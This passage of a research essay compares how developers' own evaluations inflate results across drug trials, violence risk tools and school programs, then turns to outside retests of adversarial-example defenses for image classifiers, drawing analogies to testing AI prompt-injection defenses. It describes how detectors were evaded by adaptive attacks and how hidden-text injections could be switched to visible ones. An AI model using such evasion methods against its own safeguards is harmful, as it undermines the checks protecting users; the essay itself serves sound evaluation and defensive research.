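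Several features make this a good model for measuring the effect of a tester's stake. The product and its competitor stay the same while the funder changes, so neither a better drug nor a weaker comparator can explain the difference. Using the drug's lead over its competitor also cancels out anything that helps both arms. This mattered because the comparison drugs did better in sponsored trials too. A sponsored drug's own result was 0.26 higher, but its lead was only 0.17 higher. Oostrom also used the same outcome for nearly every trial, regardless of which one the trial's own report emphasized. For antidepressants, it was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, measured at about eight weeks.

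The design can also distinguish the effect of a neutral tester from that of a hostile one. The gap should be wider when a competitor takes over from the drug's maker than when a public body does, because the competitor has a bias in the opposite direction. The table shows this pattern, with 39% for pairs that include a trial free of company funding and 83% for pairs tested only by companies. The 39% figure is the better estimate of the maker's own bias. The same caution would apply to retests of AI defenses by people who gain from breaking them.

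The sponsorship effect also seems to be larger when the manufacturer has more at stake. It was larger for the first drugs in a class than for later ones, and for drugs with more prescriptions. The link with prescriptions could be reverse causation, since exaggerated results may help a drug sell.

### Timing, patients and dose

Funders did not choose these trials at random, so sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair could differ in other ways. Sponsored trials came about four years earlier on average. A drug needs good early results to win approval, and some drugs get them by luck. Those drugs would do worse in later trials whoever paid. Oostrom checked this by adjusting for the time since approval, which lowered the effect from 0.17 to 0.14, and by dropping all trials published before approval, which gave 0.15. These results suggest that luck of this kind could explain some of the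 effect but not most of it.

Sponsors could also choose patients or doses that suit their drug. Oostrom gives the example of St. John's wort, a herbal remedy. An unsponsored meta-analysis in 1996 found that it worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found St. John's wort ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest supporters didn't claim it worked for such patients.

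In the full sample, however, sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were similar in size, length, dose, severity of illness and dropout rate. Adjusting for all of these, and for age and sex, left the effect at 0.16. Comparing only arms with the same minimum dose also gave 0.16. Oostrom then used these characteristics to predict how well each drug should do in each trial. If sponsors were choosing favorable conditions, a drug's predicted lead should have been larger in trials its maker sponsored, but it was larger by only 0.006, or 4% of the sponsorship effect.

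The confidence interval around that 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design could account for nearly half of the effect. Oostrom also had no data on some things a sponsor might influence, such as how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking their pills.

### Unpublished trials

Companies can also affect the evidence after a trial ends by deciding whether to publish the results. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, when a drug's lead was one standard deviation larger, the probability of publication was 15 percentage points higher. Among other arms, it was 3 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

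Adding the 77 trials to the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%, but many more trials never become available. To estimate how many, Oostrom searched a public registry for antidepressant trials submitted between 2006 and 2010 and found 163 that fit her criteria. Her sample contained results for only 23% of them, or roughly one in four. If each unpublished trial in her sample is counted four times, the effect falls by about 50%. If three trials are missing for every trial in the sample, published or not, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%.

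Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect. The 20% estimate comes from actual results. The 90% estimate, which she calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, relies on counting each known unpublished trial 19 times and assuming that these trials are typical of the missing ones. It is reasonable to conclude that selective publication explains a large part of the effect, but the evidence that it explains most of it is weaker.

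Files at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide a more direct measurement. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it would rather not publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared these files with the journal articles about the same trials. Differences in drugs, patients or comparators therefore can't explain a gap between the two.

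For 12 older antidepressants, the average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. These are standard deviations between patients, so the inflation of 0.10 can be compared with the 0.15 for psychotherapy. Of the 37 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, only four appeared in a journal with a matching conclusion. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that switching from published to FDA data reduced the apparent benefit by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) but by 41% for nefazodone.

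Some trials are published in a misleading form. Two trials of desvenlafaxine, a newer antidepressant, failed to show a benefit in the FDA's analysis. The company published them only as a pooled paper, which reported a statistically significant benefit using a different method of handling patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would not have made the result significant. The paper's abstract omitted the separate, nonsignificant results, which first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

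### Registration before the trial starts

In 2005, the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them on a public list before enrolling patients. Registration lets outsiders see when a trial's results are missing and check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers planned to measure.

In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 before the requirement to about 0.07 afterward, a statistically significant drop. Registered trials showed no sponsorship effect on average, but they made up only 12% of the sample, and their difference from unregistered trials was only marginally significant.

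Turner and colleagues also found an improvement when they examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Fifteen of the trials were negative, and journals published seven of those (47%) with a conclusion that matched the negative result, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

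It is hard to know how much of this is due to registration. A 2007 US law also required companies to post results, and lawsuits and critical studies were making selective publication riskier. Registration doesn't ensure that results are published, as the 23% figure shows, so if it reduced the bias, it can't have done so simply by getting all the results out. It may have discouraged companies from changing outcomes partway through a trial, but Oostrom's data do not test this.

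Compliance is still incomplete. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to the law had no results in the US registry. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of them responsible for publicly funded trials. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that by October the FDA was sending formal noncompliance letters, including to Duchesnay and Addex. In Europe, a study found that half of all medicine trials were violating a new transparency law, Bruckner (2026) reported in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. The European Medicines Agency has since begun to address the violations.

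### Highly cited trials and animal studies

Sponsored trials still usually favor the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials published in those years. Of the 409 with any industry funding, 89% concluded in favor of the sponsored treatment. The share was 92.1% where industry was the only funder and 80.2% where it shared the cost, an odds ratio of 2.9 but a risk ratio of only 1.15.

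Siena and colleagues say that these figures do not necessarily prove bias, because they did not compare the same treatments under different funders, and doctors may cite a trial often because it succeeded. Still, the trials with the weakest designs favored sponsors most. Of the 92 industry-funded trials that did not randomize patients, usually because there was no comparison group, 90 had favorable conclusions. Outsiders could seldom check the analysis, since both data and code were available for only three of the 600 trials.

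Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, show the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 63 studies of whether statins reduce artery disease in animals. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in studies without industry funding and about 0.7 in studies with it. Differences in blinding or randomization did not explain the gap. But only three of the studies were funded solely by industry, and the studies were not matched by drug or animal, whereas Oostrom's trials were matched by drug.

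Krauth and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from underestimating a drug at this stage, because human trials are expensive and testing a weak drug would waste money. If so, the direction of a bias would depend on what the tester stands to gain from the result. Academic researchers may also have had their own reasons to want a large effect. The studies' conclusions, however, followed the more familiar pattern, favoring the statin in 18 of the 19 studies with industry funding and 21 of the 28 without it.

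## Violence risk tools validated by their designers

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use violence risk tools to estimate how likely a person is to become violent or commit another crime. The result can affect a sentence, a release date or the level of supervision afterward. These tools are more like an AI defense than a drug or a therapy is, because they sort people into risk groups as an injection detector sorts text into safe and suspicious. Researchers test a tool by scoring a group of people and then checking, usually in arrest and conviction records, who offended over the following months or years. The tool's designer doesn't control those records, so one might expect the designer's stake to matter less than in a therapy trial.

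There are two main types of violence risk tool. Actuarial tools, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), assign points for a fixed list of factors and convert the total into a probability of offending. Structured clinical judgment tools, such as the HCR-20, give clinicians a list of factors to consider but let them decide whether the risk is low, moderate or high. If a tool performs well, its designer can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert testimony, and may gain research funding and recognition.

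### The diagnostic odds ratio

Each person in such a test falls into one of four groups, depending on the tool's rating and on what the person later did. In this hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 people reoffend:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as higher risk | 202 | 280 |
| Rated low risk | 98 | 420 |

The diagnostic odds ratio divides the odds of a flag among people who reoffended by the odds of a flag among people who did not. Here the odds are 202 to 98 (2.06) and 280 to 420 (0.67), so the ratio is about 3.1. A tool that flagged people at random would score 1. A tool that flagged 242 of the 300 reoffenders, with the same 280 false alarms, would score about 6.3 and catch 81% of reoffenders instead of 67%.

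These two ratios are close to the averages for independent researchers' and designers' samples. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, collected 83 studies of the nine most common tools, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. They counted a sample as a designer's if an author of the study had also written the original English version of the tool, a criterion that is much easier to check than a researcher's beliefs. The average diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 in the 12 designers' samples (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the 92 independent ones (2.45 to 3.88).

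The designers' figure is therefore about twice as high, a wider gap than the average ratio of 1.31 for believers in therapy trials.

In 25 of the 83 studies Singh and colleagues examined, an author had designed or translated the tool under test, and none of the 25 papers disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have disclosed the conflict to a journal that did not print it.

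### What changes the estimate

| Comparison | Designers | Independent | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 6.22 | 3.08 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Actuarial tools | 5.38 | 2.56 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Structured clinical judgment | 8.60 | 5.07 | 1.7 | 0.26 |
| Journal articles | 6.13 | 3.09 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Theses, reports and conference papers | 8.73 | 3.07 | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Translators counted as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 0.13 |

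Designers got better results with both types of tool, although neither difference is statistically significant on its own. Adding translators, who usually have a weaker stake, to the designer group shrinks the gap. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as specific to journal articles, but only two of the designers' samples came from other sources, too few to show that the effect is absent there.

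The result depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between higher and lower risk. The figures above count people at moderate risk as flagged and come from the 94 samples with suitable data. When the team flagged only people at high risk, using all 104 samples, the estimated ratio of designers' results to independent results fell to about 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.31). With translators counted as designers, the effect disappeared. The tools therefore look better in designers' studies mainly at separating low-risk people from everyone else, and there is no clear evidence that they look better at identifying the most dangerous people.

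Singh and colleagues then adjusted for type of offense, share of white participants and average age, since designers may test a tool on people similar to those they built it on. The P value rose to 0.08, which they take as a sign that these factors may explain some of the effect of authorship. But the estimated effect grew after the adjustment, from 0.83 to 1.02 on a logarithmic scale. It lost significance because the estimate became less precise, so the adjustment gives little reason to think these factors explain the effect.

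Authorship remained significant, and the results changed little, after separate adjustments for whether the study was prospective, how well raters agreed and whether they were trained in the tool. These checks are weak because raters were reported to be trained for only 37 of the 104 samples, and a measure of rater agreement was available for only 56.

The designers' and independent samples also cover different mixes of tools, which makes their averages harder to compare. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised accounts for 21 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers'. Its author built it to measure personality, not to predict violence, so it may lower the independent average for reasons unrelated to whether researchers had a stake in the tool. Oostrom could compare the same pair of drugs under different funders, but no violence risk tool had enough studies by its designers for a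 similar comparison of each tool. The most any tool had was three.

### A dispute between designers and outsiders

An earlier study, *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008), avoided some of this problem by covering only three actuarial tools: the VRAG, the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) and the Static-99, which predicts sexual and violent reoffending. The correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.37 in studies by the tools' developers and 0.28 in independent ones. If about 30% of the people reoffend, this gap is roughly equivalent to a relative odds ratio of 1.5. It remained significant when the team left out the first validation study of each tool, in which a good result might partly reflect a close fit to the original data. No other study characteristic they tested made a significant difference.

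Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey, who helped design the VRAG and the SORAG, replied in 2010 with their own analysis. According to Singh and colleagues, the three designers added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar accuracy whether or not a designer was an author. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

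The choice of measure matters for two reasons. The diagnostic odds ratio uses only one cut-off, while the AUC uses every possible cut-off, so an advantage at the line between low and moderate risk can double the odds ratio and have less effect on the AUC. Differences also look smaller when expressed as AUCs. Under common assumptions about how scores are distributed, odds ratios of 3.08 and 6.22 correspond to AUCs of about 0.67 and 0.76, which a reader could easily regard as similar.

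However, Harris, Rice and Quinsey also changed the set of studies, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the studies. Their removal of overlapping samples did improve on the 2008 analysis. They reported no statistical test of the difference, so their result does not rule out an authorship effect. In her master's thesis, Laura Guy likewise found similar AUCs, but she relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which can occur even when a difference is significant. Designers of several well-known clinical judgment tools supervised the thesis.

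The designers of the Level of Service tools, which predict general reoffending, found an allegiance effect in research on their own tools. In the studies discussed so far, only outsiders had found one, and those who found none were designers or had designers as supervisors. The designers' review, *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* (Andrews, Bonta and colleagues, 2011), reported higher accuracy when investigators had an allegiance to the tools and when the follow-up was longer. Depending on the combination of the two, the average correlation with reoffending ranged from the 0.20s to the 0.40s.

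### Better training or selective reporting

Andrews and colleagues propose that allegiant investigators get better results because they use the tools properly and work with agencies that support risk assessment. They compare this to the difference between a demonstration project and routine practice. The effect of allegiance became nonsignificant when they controlled for whether a study was Canadian. This could mean that Canadian criminal records are more complete, or that the tools work best in their country of origin. But the tools' main designers worked in Canada, so the control may also have removed part of the allegiance effect.

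The people using a tool probably affect its accuracy. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, describe a test of the ERG22+, a tool for assessing extremists. Two researchers with at least five years' experience of the tool rated 50 cases with an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When 33 trained practitioners rated two cases, their agreement scores were only 0.47 and 0.59. Raters who disagree this much can't all be accurate, and a designer who recruits only experienced raters will avoid much of that error.

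The same gap could also arise because designers leave out unfavorable results. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, a commentary on the study by Blair and colleagues, point out that designers may not submit disappointing studies to journals. If journals rejected negative studies regardless of who wrote them, that would not explain the gap between designers and outsiders. Designers may also report only some of the outcomes they measured. Lilienfeld and Jones cite a study of medical trials in which about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and these were about twice as likely to be nonsignificant as significant. Among authors who said they had reported everything, 32% had described an outcome in their methods that was missing from their results.

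Designers also make many choices in the analysis, such as which participants to exclude and how to handle missing data. They may look for errors only when a result disappoints them. They may make most of these choices in good faith. Since the causes of the effect are still unknown, Lilienfeld and Jones suggest the more neutral name "investigator effect."

Comparing different types of violence risk tools could help narrow down the cause of the allegiance effect. If the effect arises when people administer and score a tool, it should be larger for tools that leave more to the rater's judgment. If it isn't, it probably arises in the analysis or reporting. Singh and colleagues' estimates are slightly larger for actuarial tools, which leave less to judgment (a ratio of 2.1, against 1.7). By this reasoning, the result points toward analysis and reporting, but Singh and colleagues argue that actuarial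 tools have stricter instructions and so lose more accuracy when outsiders depart from them. There are too few designers' samples for the difference to support either explanation.

Selective reporting of cut-offs is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Singh and colleagues used the standard cut-offs in each tool's manual and asked authors to reanalyze their data where a paper had used others, so designers could not benefit from choosing the cut-off that worked best in their sample. However, the team could not recover studies that designers had never disclosed.

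The independent figure is the safer guide for a prison choosing a tool, whichever explanation is right. If better training explains the designers' higher accuracy, a prison can achieve it only if it matches their training and supervision.

### Reviews that set designers' studies aside

Some later reviewers have addressed the problem by excluding designers' studies from their main results. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) looked for tests of 11 widely used tools on new groups of offenders. Their main analysis included only independent studies with more than 500 participants, where AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Studies by developers typically reported higher AUCs, they found, but so did small studies. The highest figure for the Static-99 came from a small study partly conducted by its developers, so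 the effects of study size and developer involvement are hard to separate.

Excluding the studies that were not independent left 27 of the 36 that Fazel and colleagues found, but only 177,711 of the 597,665 people, or 30%. Two tools, the Ohio Risk Assessment System and the Offender Assessment System used in England and Wales, had been tested only by their developers, and another two had no eligible tests. Fazel and colleagues attribute the shortage of independent tests partly to funding, since government agencies pay for most of this research and many commission a tool's developers to evaluate it.

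Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, applied a similar rule to tools for patients leaving secure hospitals. They pooled only independent tests with at least 100 patients and obtained average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for violent reoffending. Seena Fazel was an author of both reviews and of the 2013 study, so these examples show the practice of one research group more than a change across the field. The group also has a stake in one tool, OxRec. The 2022 review calls OxRec a better-quality tool and cites an AUC of 0.76 for it, for comparison with the sentencing tools. That figure comes from a study led by Fazel, in which the same team developed and tested OxRec.

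Tools for predicting violent extremism have even fewer independent tests. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found 20 eligible studies of six tools. Thirteen of the studies were on the TRAP-18, a commercial 18-item checklist. Its lead developer, J. Reid Meloy, was an author of eight of the 13 and may receive royalties. Four of the 13 tested whether total scores distinguished people who had committed extremist violence from people who had not. The average correlation was 0.62, well above the roughly 0.38 for the Static-99R and 0.48 for the VRAG, which have been studied far more.

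The one study of the four that Meloy co-authored had the lowest correlation, 0.21, so his involvement doesn't explain this high average. Without that study, the average rises to 0.71. The highest correlation, 0.82, came from a study in which only two of the 44 people had committed extremist violence. All four studies were retrospective, so the outcome was already known when researchers scored each person, which could have influenced the scores. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found no study of any extremism tool that scored people first and then waited to see who became violent.

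## School programs graded on tests their developers wrote

The developer of a school program often writes the test used to judge whether the program worked, just as the developer of an AI defense often builds the attacks used to test it. By contrast, researchers check violence risk tools against arrest records, which the tools' designers don't control. Education researchers have measured how results differ when a developer runs or pays for an evaluation and, separately, when someone with a stake in the program writes the test.

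Much of their evidence comes from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive of evaluations that the US Department of Education launched in 2002 to help schools choose products. Most of the studies compare the test scores of students who used a program with those of students who did not. A good result helps sell a program, because some low-achieving schools must choose programs with rigorous evidence to receive federal improvement funds.

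### Who ran the evaluation

In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) sorted evaluations in the Clearinghouse by whether the program's developer had conducted or funded them. Comparing evaluations of the same program and controlling for other study features, they found effects 1.7 times as large in the developers' evaluations as in the independent ones. At that ratio, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations in an independent study would be about 0.34 in a developer's study.

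According to the Hechinger Report's coverage of a 2019 draft, the study drew on 73 studies by developers and 96 independent ones, all of reading and math programs. Eighteen programs had both kinds of study, and for those the developers' studies found gains about 80% larger. As with Oostrom's pairs of drugs, both kinds of study tested the same products, so better programs can't explain the difference. The published abstract, which appears in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, draws the same conclusion. But developers may also train teachers better than an outsider would, and comparing studies of the same program doesn't rule that out.

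Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers are unlikely to publish a failed trial and may relabel it a pilot. They can also choose which students to count. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that dropped struggling students who didn't finish the program but kept struggling students in the comparison group. This would have made the program look better even if it had taught nothing. Many studies did not disclose a developer's funding, so readers often can't tell when to look for such choices. Wolf had to ask the researchers who had funded their studies.

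### Who wrote the test

Developers also often write their own tests, and an independent evaluator may do so too. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin examined the choice of test in 373 studies from the Clearinghouse, with 1,553 effect sizes. According to EdCentral, they divided the tests into four kinds: independent broad tests, which cover a whole subject; independent narrow tests, which cover one part of it; tests by the program's developer; and tests by the study's own authors.

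Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, report a typical effect of 0.10 standard deviations on independent broad tests and 0.17 on independent narrow ones. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, compared tests within the same study and found effects 0.24 to 0.32 larger on tests made by researchers or developers than on independent tests. That difference is at least twice the typical effect on a broad test. A better program or a better-run trial cannot easily explain it, because the program and the study are the same.

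Other reviews found the same pattern. Across 645 studies, Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin found effects about twice as large on experimenters' own tests. Slavin reported on HuffPost that an analysis of the Clearinghouse by Marta Pellegrini found average effects of 0.52 on researchers' and developers' tests and 0.19 on independent ones. In *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects Are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, Halpin and Gilbert (2024) cite reviews that found gaps of 0.30 in math and 0.27 in science. In both of those reviews, who wrote the test was more strongly related to the results than any other feature of the method, including whether the researchers assigned students at random.

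### Tests of what only one group was taught

A developer can write an honest test and still get a gap like this. Suppose a vocabulary program teaches 50 words, and its developer tests children on 20 of them. On average, children in the comparison group know 8 of the 20, and children in the program know 14. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 words, the effect size is 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large.

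An independent tester instead draws 20 words at random from the 5,000 that children of this age might meet. On average, the program taught only 0.2 of those words. If it raises the chance of knowing a taught word from 40% to 70% and does nothing else, the average score rises by 0.06 words, an effect size of 0.015. Both results are accurate, but only the second gives much information about the children's overall vocabulary.

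In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden call the developer's test in a case like this a measure inherent to the treatment, meaning that it covers content that only the program group learned. Such a test shows that students learn content when they are taught it, but not that the content is worth teaching or that the program teaches it well.

Who wrote the test does not settle whether it is inherent. If a program teaches algebra a year early, a standardized algebra test is inherent to it, because the comparison students haven't studied algebra yet. A developer's own test can be fair if both groups learn the same content by different methods. Slavin and Madden also count a test as inherent if only the program group has practiced its unusual format, such as answering on a computer. (Training an AI defense on the templates that later appear in its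 test attacks would create a similar advantage.)

Slavin and Madden applied these rules to three of the Clearinghouse's reviews. In seven math studies, the average effect was 0.45 on inherent tests and −0.03 on independent ones. In ten beginning reading studies, the averages were 0.51 and 0.06. Slavin and Madden had a position to defend, since Slavin had written reviews for the rival Best Evidence Encyclopedia, which excludes inherent tests. They also sorted the tests themselves, when the effect sizes were already public. This may be one reason their gaps are among the largest, though reviews that sorted tests only by who wrote them also found substantial gaps.

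The choice of test affected the advice that schools received. One randomized study of Saxon Math, using a test keyed to the program, found an effect size of 0.65. Several other studies found almost no effect on conventional tests, but the Clearinghouse rated the program as having "positive effects."

Results also depend heavily on the comparison group, as shown by one study of Daisy Quest, software that teaches children to hear the separate sounds in words. Children who used it scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had no such lessons. On the same tests, they scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than children whose teacher covered the same material. A developer who reported only the first comparison would have shown that the software was better than nothing, and a school might have bought it even though it did worse than the school's own teachers. A test that compares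 a defended AI agent only with an undefended one has the same limitation, because it can show only that the defense is better than none.

Leaders of the What Works Clearinghouse replied that tests vary continuously in how closely they match a program, so reviewers can't reliably decide which ones match too closely. Slavin and Madden thought their own rules were usually easy to apply. The Clearinghouse has since adopted its own check, in which reviewers assess whether tests of literacy, math and general achievement are independent.

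### Effects on individual questions

To find the source of the gap, Halpin and Gilbert examined students' answers to individual questions. If a program improves reading in general, the gains should follow a consistent pattern across the whole test. Gains confined to a few questions would disappear on a test that asked different ones. The researchers therefore estimated each effect twice, first as the usual average over all questions and then with a method that gives little or no weight to questions whose results differ sharply from the rest. If eight of ten questions show a gain of 0.05 and two show 0.80, the average is 0.20, while the second estimate is close to 0.05.

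In 34 datasets from 22 trials, the effect was 0.30 larger on researchers' tests than on independent tests. When Halpin and Gilbert accounted for the difference between the two estimates, the gap fell to about 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. Gilbert and Soland measured how unevenly the gains were spread across questions, which explained much less of the gap. The 2024 version of their paper explained more, using fewer trials and also considering whether gains fell on easy or hard questions. In *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, Halpin gives the highest share of the gap explained.

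| Analysis | Gap between researchers' and independent tests | Gap after allowing for differences between questions | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpin and Gilbert | 0.30 | 0.16 | 47% |
| Gilbert and Soland, 2024 version | 0.24 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Gilbert and Soland, 2026 version | 0.14 | 0.12 | 15% |
| Halpin | 0.25 | 0.08 | 68% |

These estimates differ too much to show how much of the gap comes from a few unusual questions. The samples are small, and only a handful of Gilbert and Soland's trials had usable data from both kinds of test, so differences between programs may affect the comparison.

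The method also can't detect bias when every question favors the program about equally. In the vocabulary example, all 20 questions test words the program taught, so they should show similar gains and both estimates would be about 1.5. Halpin and Gilbert acknowledge that the second estimate can fail when half or more of the questions are affected. The unexplained part of the gap may therefore also come from the choice of questions.

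Gilbert and Soland suggest that researchers try to match their test questions to the program but can only partly predict which ones will show gains. In one vocabulary trial with an average effect of about 0.5, the word "settle" showed an effect of more than 3, although the program reportedly did not teach it directly. Such imperfect matching would explain why gains on researchers' own tests are both larger and more uneven, even if no one intended to mislead.

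Some of the gap may also come from the unit of measurement, because the size of a standard deviation varies with the test and the students. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a Center for Global Development working paper on 197 early reading studies, found that reading one more word per minute could equal anything from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations. Researchers' own tests were the most common kind in those studies and the hardest to compare.

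### When a narrow test is fair

Researchers also have good reasons to write their own tests. Schneider, then head of the US government's education research agency, notes in *Making Common Measures More Common* (2020) that existing tests may not cover what a program teaches or may not be sensitive enough to detect small changes. A broad test can easily miss a real effect. Sims and colleagues found that in trials commissioned by two large funders, one American and one British, the typical 95% confidence interval was 0.24 standard deviations wide. At that width, an estimated effect of 0.10 on a broad test has an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, so researchers can't rule out that the program does nothing. An estimated effect of 0.17 on a narrow test has an interval from 0.05 to 0.29, which excludes zero.

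Sims and colleagues argue that narrow tests suit trials of a theory, where the question is whether an effect exists and in which direction. In their example, undergraduates learned to explain mathematical proofs to themselves as they read, then scored 0.95 standard deviations higher than others on a comprehension test that the researchers wrote. The result supports the theory that self-explanation helps, but it doesn't show that a university should choose this training over another kind. That choice requires a broad test that researchers have also used on the alternatives.

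However, sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Independent narrow tests are also more sensitive than broad ones, but the typical effect they measure is only 0.07 larger. Within the same study, the gap between tests made by researchers or developers and independent tests is at least three times that. This comparison is rough because developers' tests may be even narrower than the independent narrow ones.

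A narrow test is justified when the comparison group had a fair chance to learn the content, or when the content is valuable in itself and the developer claims only that children learned it. The vocabulary developer can truthfully say that children learned many of the 50 words. But neither the developer nor a reviewer averaging results can justify presenting the effect of 1.5 as an improvement in vocabulary generally.

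An AI developer could similarly argue for a specialized test of a defense against a narrow class of attack, such as instructions hidden in the invisible text of a web page. This would be reasonable, because a general benchmark might contain so few of these attacks that stopping all of them would barely change the score. The developer would need to define the class before testing and limit the claim to it. Ideally, someone other than the developer would write the test attacks and sample the whole class, including versions the developer had not seen.

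Even then, the result may be less useful than a narrow gain in a classroom. A child who has learned 50 words still knows them when a test covers other words, but an attacker who fails with invisible text may succeed by making the same instructions visible. A narrow defense therefore gives substantial protection only if the attacker can't easily switch to another method, for example because a separate measure guards against visible instructions.

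Schneider's agency planned to let researchers use their own tests but to reject funding applications that didn't also include a common test. A developer of a narrow defense could follow the same rule by reporting results on a general benchmark alongside those from the specialized test, so that readers can see how much of the agent's overall risk remains.

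## Image-classifier defenses broken after publication, 2017 to 2020

Outsiders have often retested published defenses in machine-learning security, so their results can be compared with the developers' own. The earliest large retests covered image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as trucks and cats. Four of these studies appeared between 2017 and 2020, and nearly every defense they tested did worse than its developers had reported.

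### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

In 2013, two research groups showed that an attacker can make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker usually computes the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The attacker changes every pixel a little, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping each color value within a fixed distance of the original, commonly 8 units on a 0-to-255 scale. The standard version of this attack is projected gradient descent (PGD).

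Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Nobody can measure it exactly for a large network. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photos, consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which can take up to 17 values under the usual limit, so there are too many combinations to test. Testers instead run an attack and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly.

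The number of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack is only an upper bound on the number for which it is robust, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that picture, but an attack may fail either because no adversarial example exists or because it was too weak to find one.

### Ten detectors

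By 2017, many developers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose any.

Some of the detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner that didn't try to evade it, the detector caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. In this kind of test, six of the ten methods were much less effective than their developers believed.

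Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images of handwritten digits. The difference arose because attacks tended to fill the blank borders of the digit images with faint marks. It disappeared on color photos, which have no such borders.

The detector that held up best ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. The first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that gradient descent handled the attack's objective badly, so they rewrote the objective and evaded the detector 98% of the time. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt could truthfully have reported that the defense resisted an adaptive attack.

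Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the developers had not released their code. They found one detector very hard to train, so its poor results may be partly due to their reimplementation. The later retests mostly used the developers' own code or models, so this is less of a concern for them.

### Obfuscated gradients

The next retest was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. It examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network and did not rest on a mathematical proof. The attacks completely defeated six of these nine defenses and partly defeated another.

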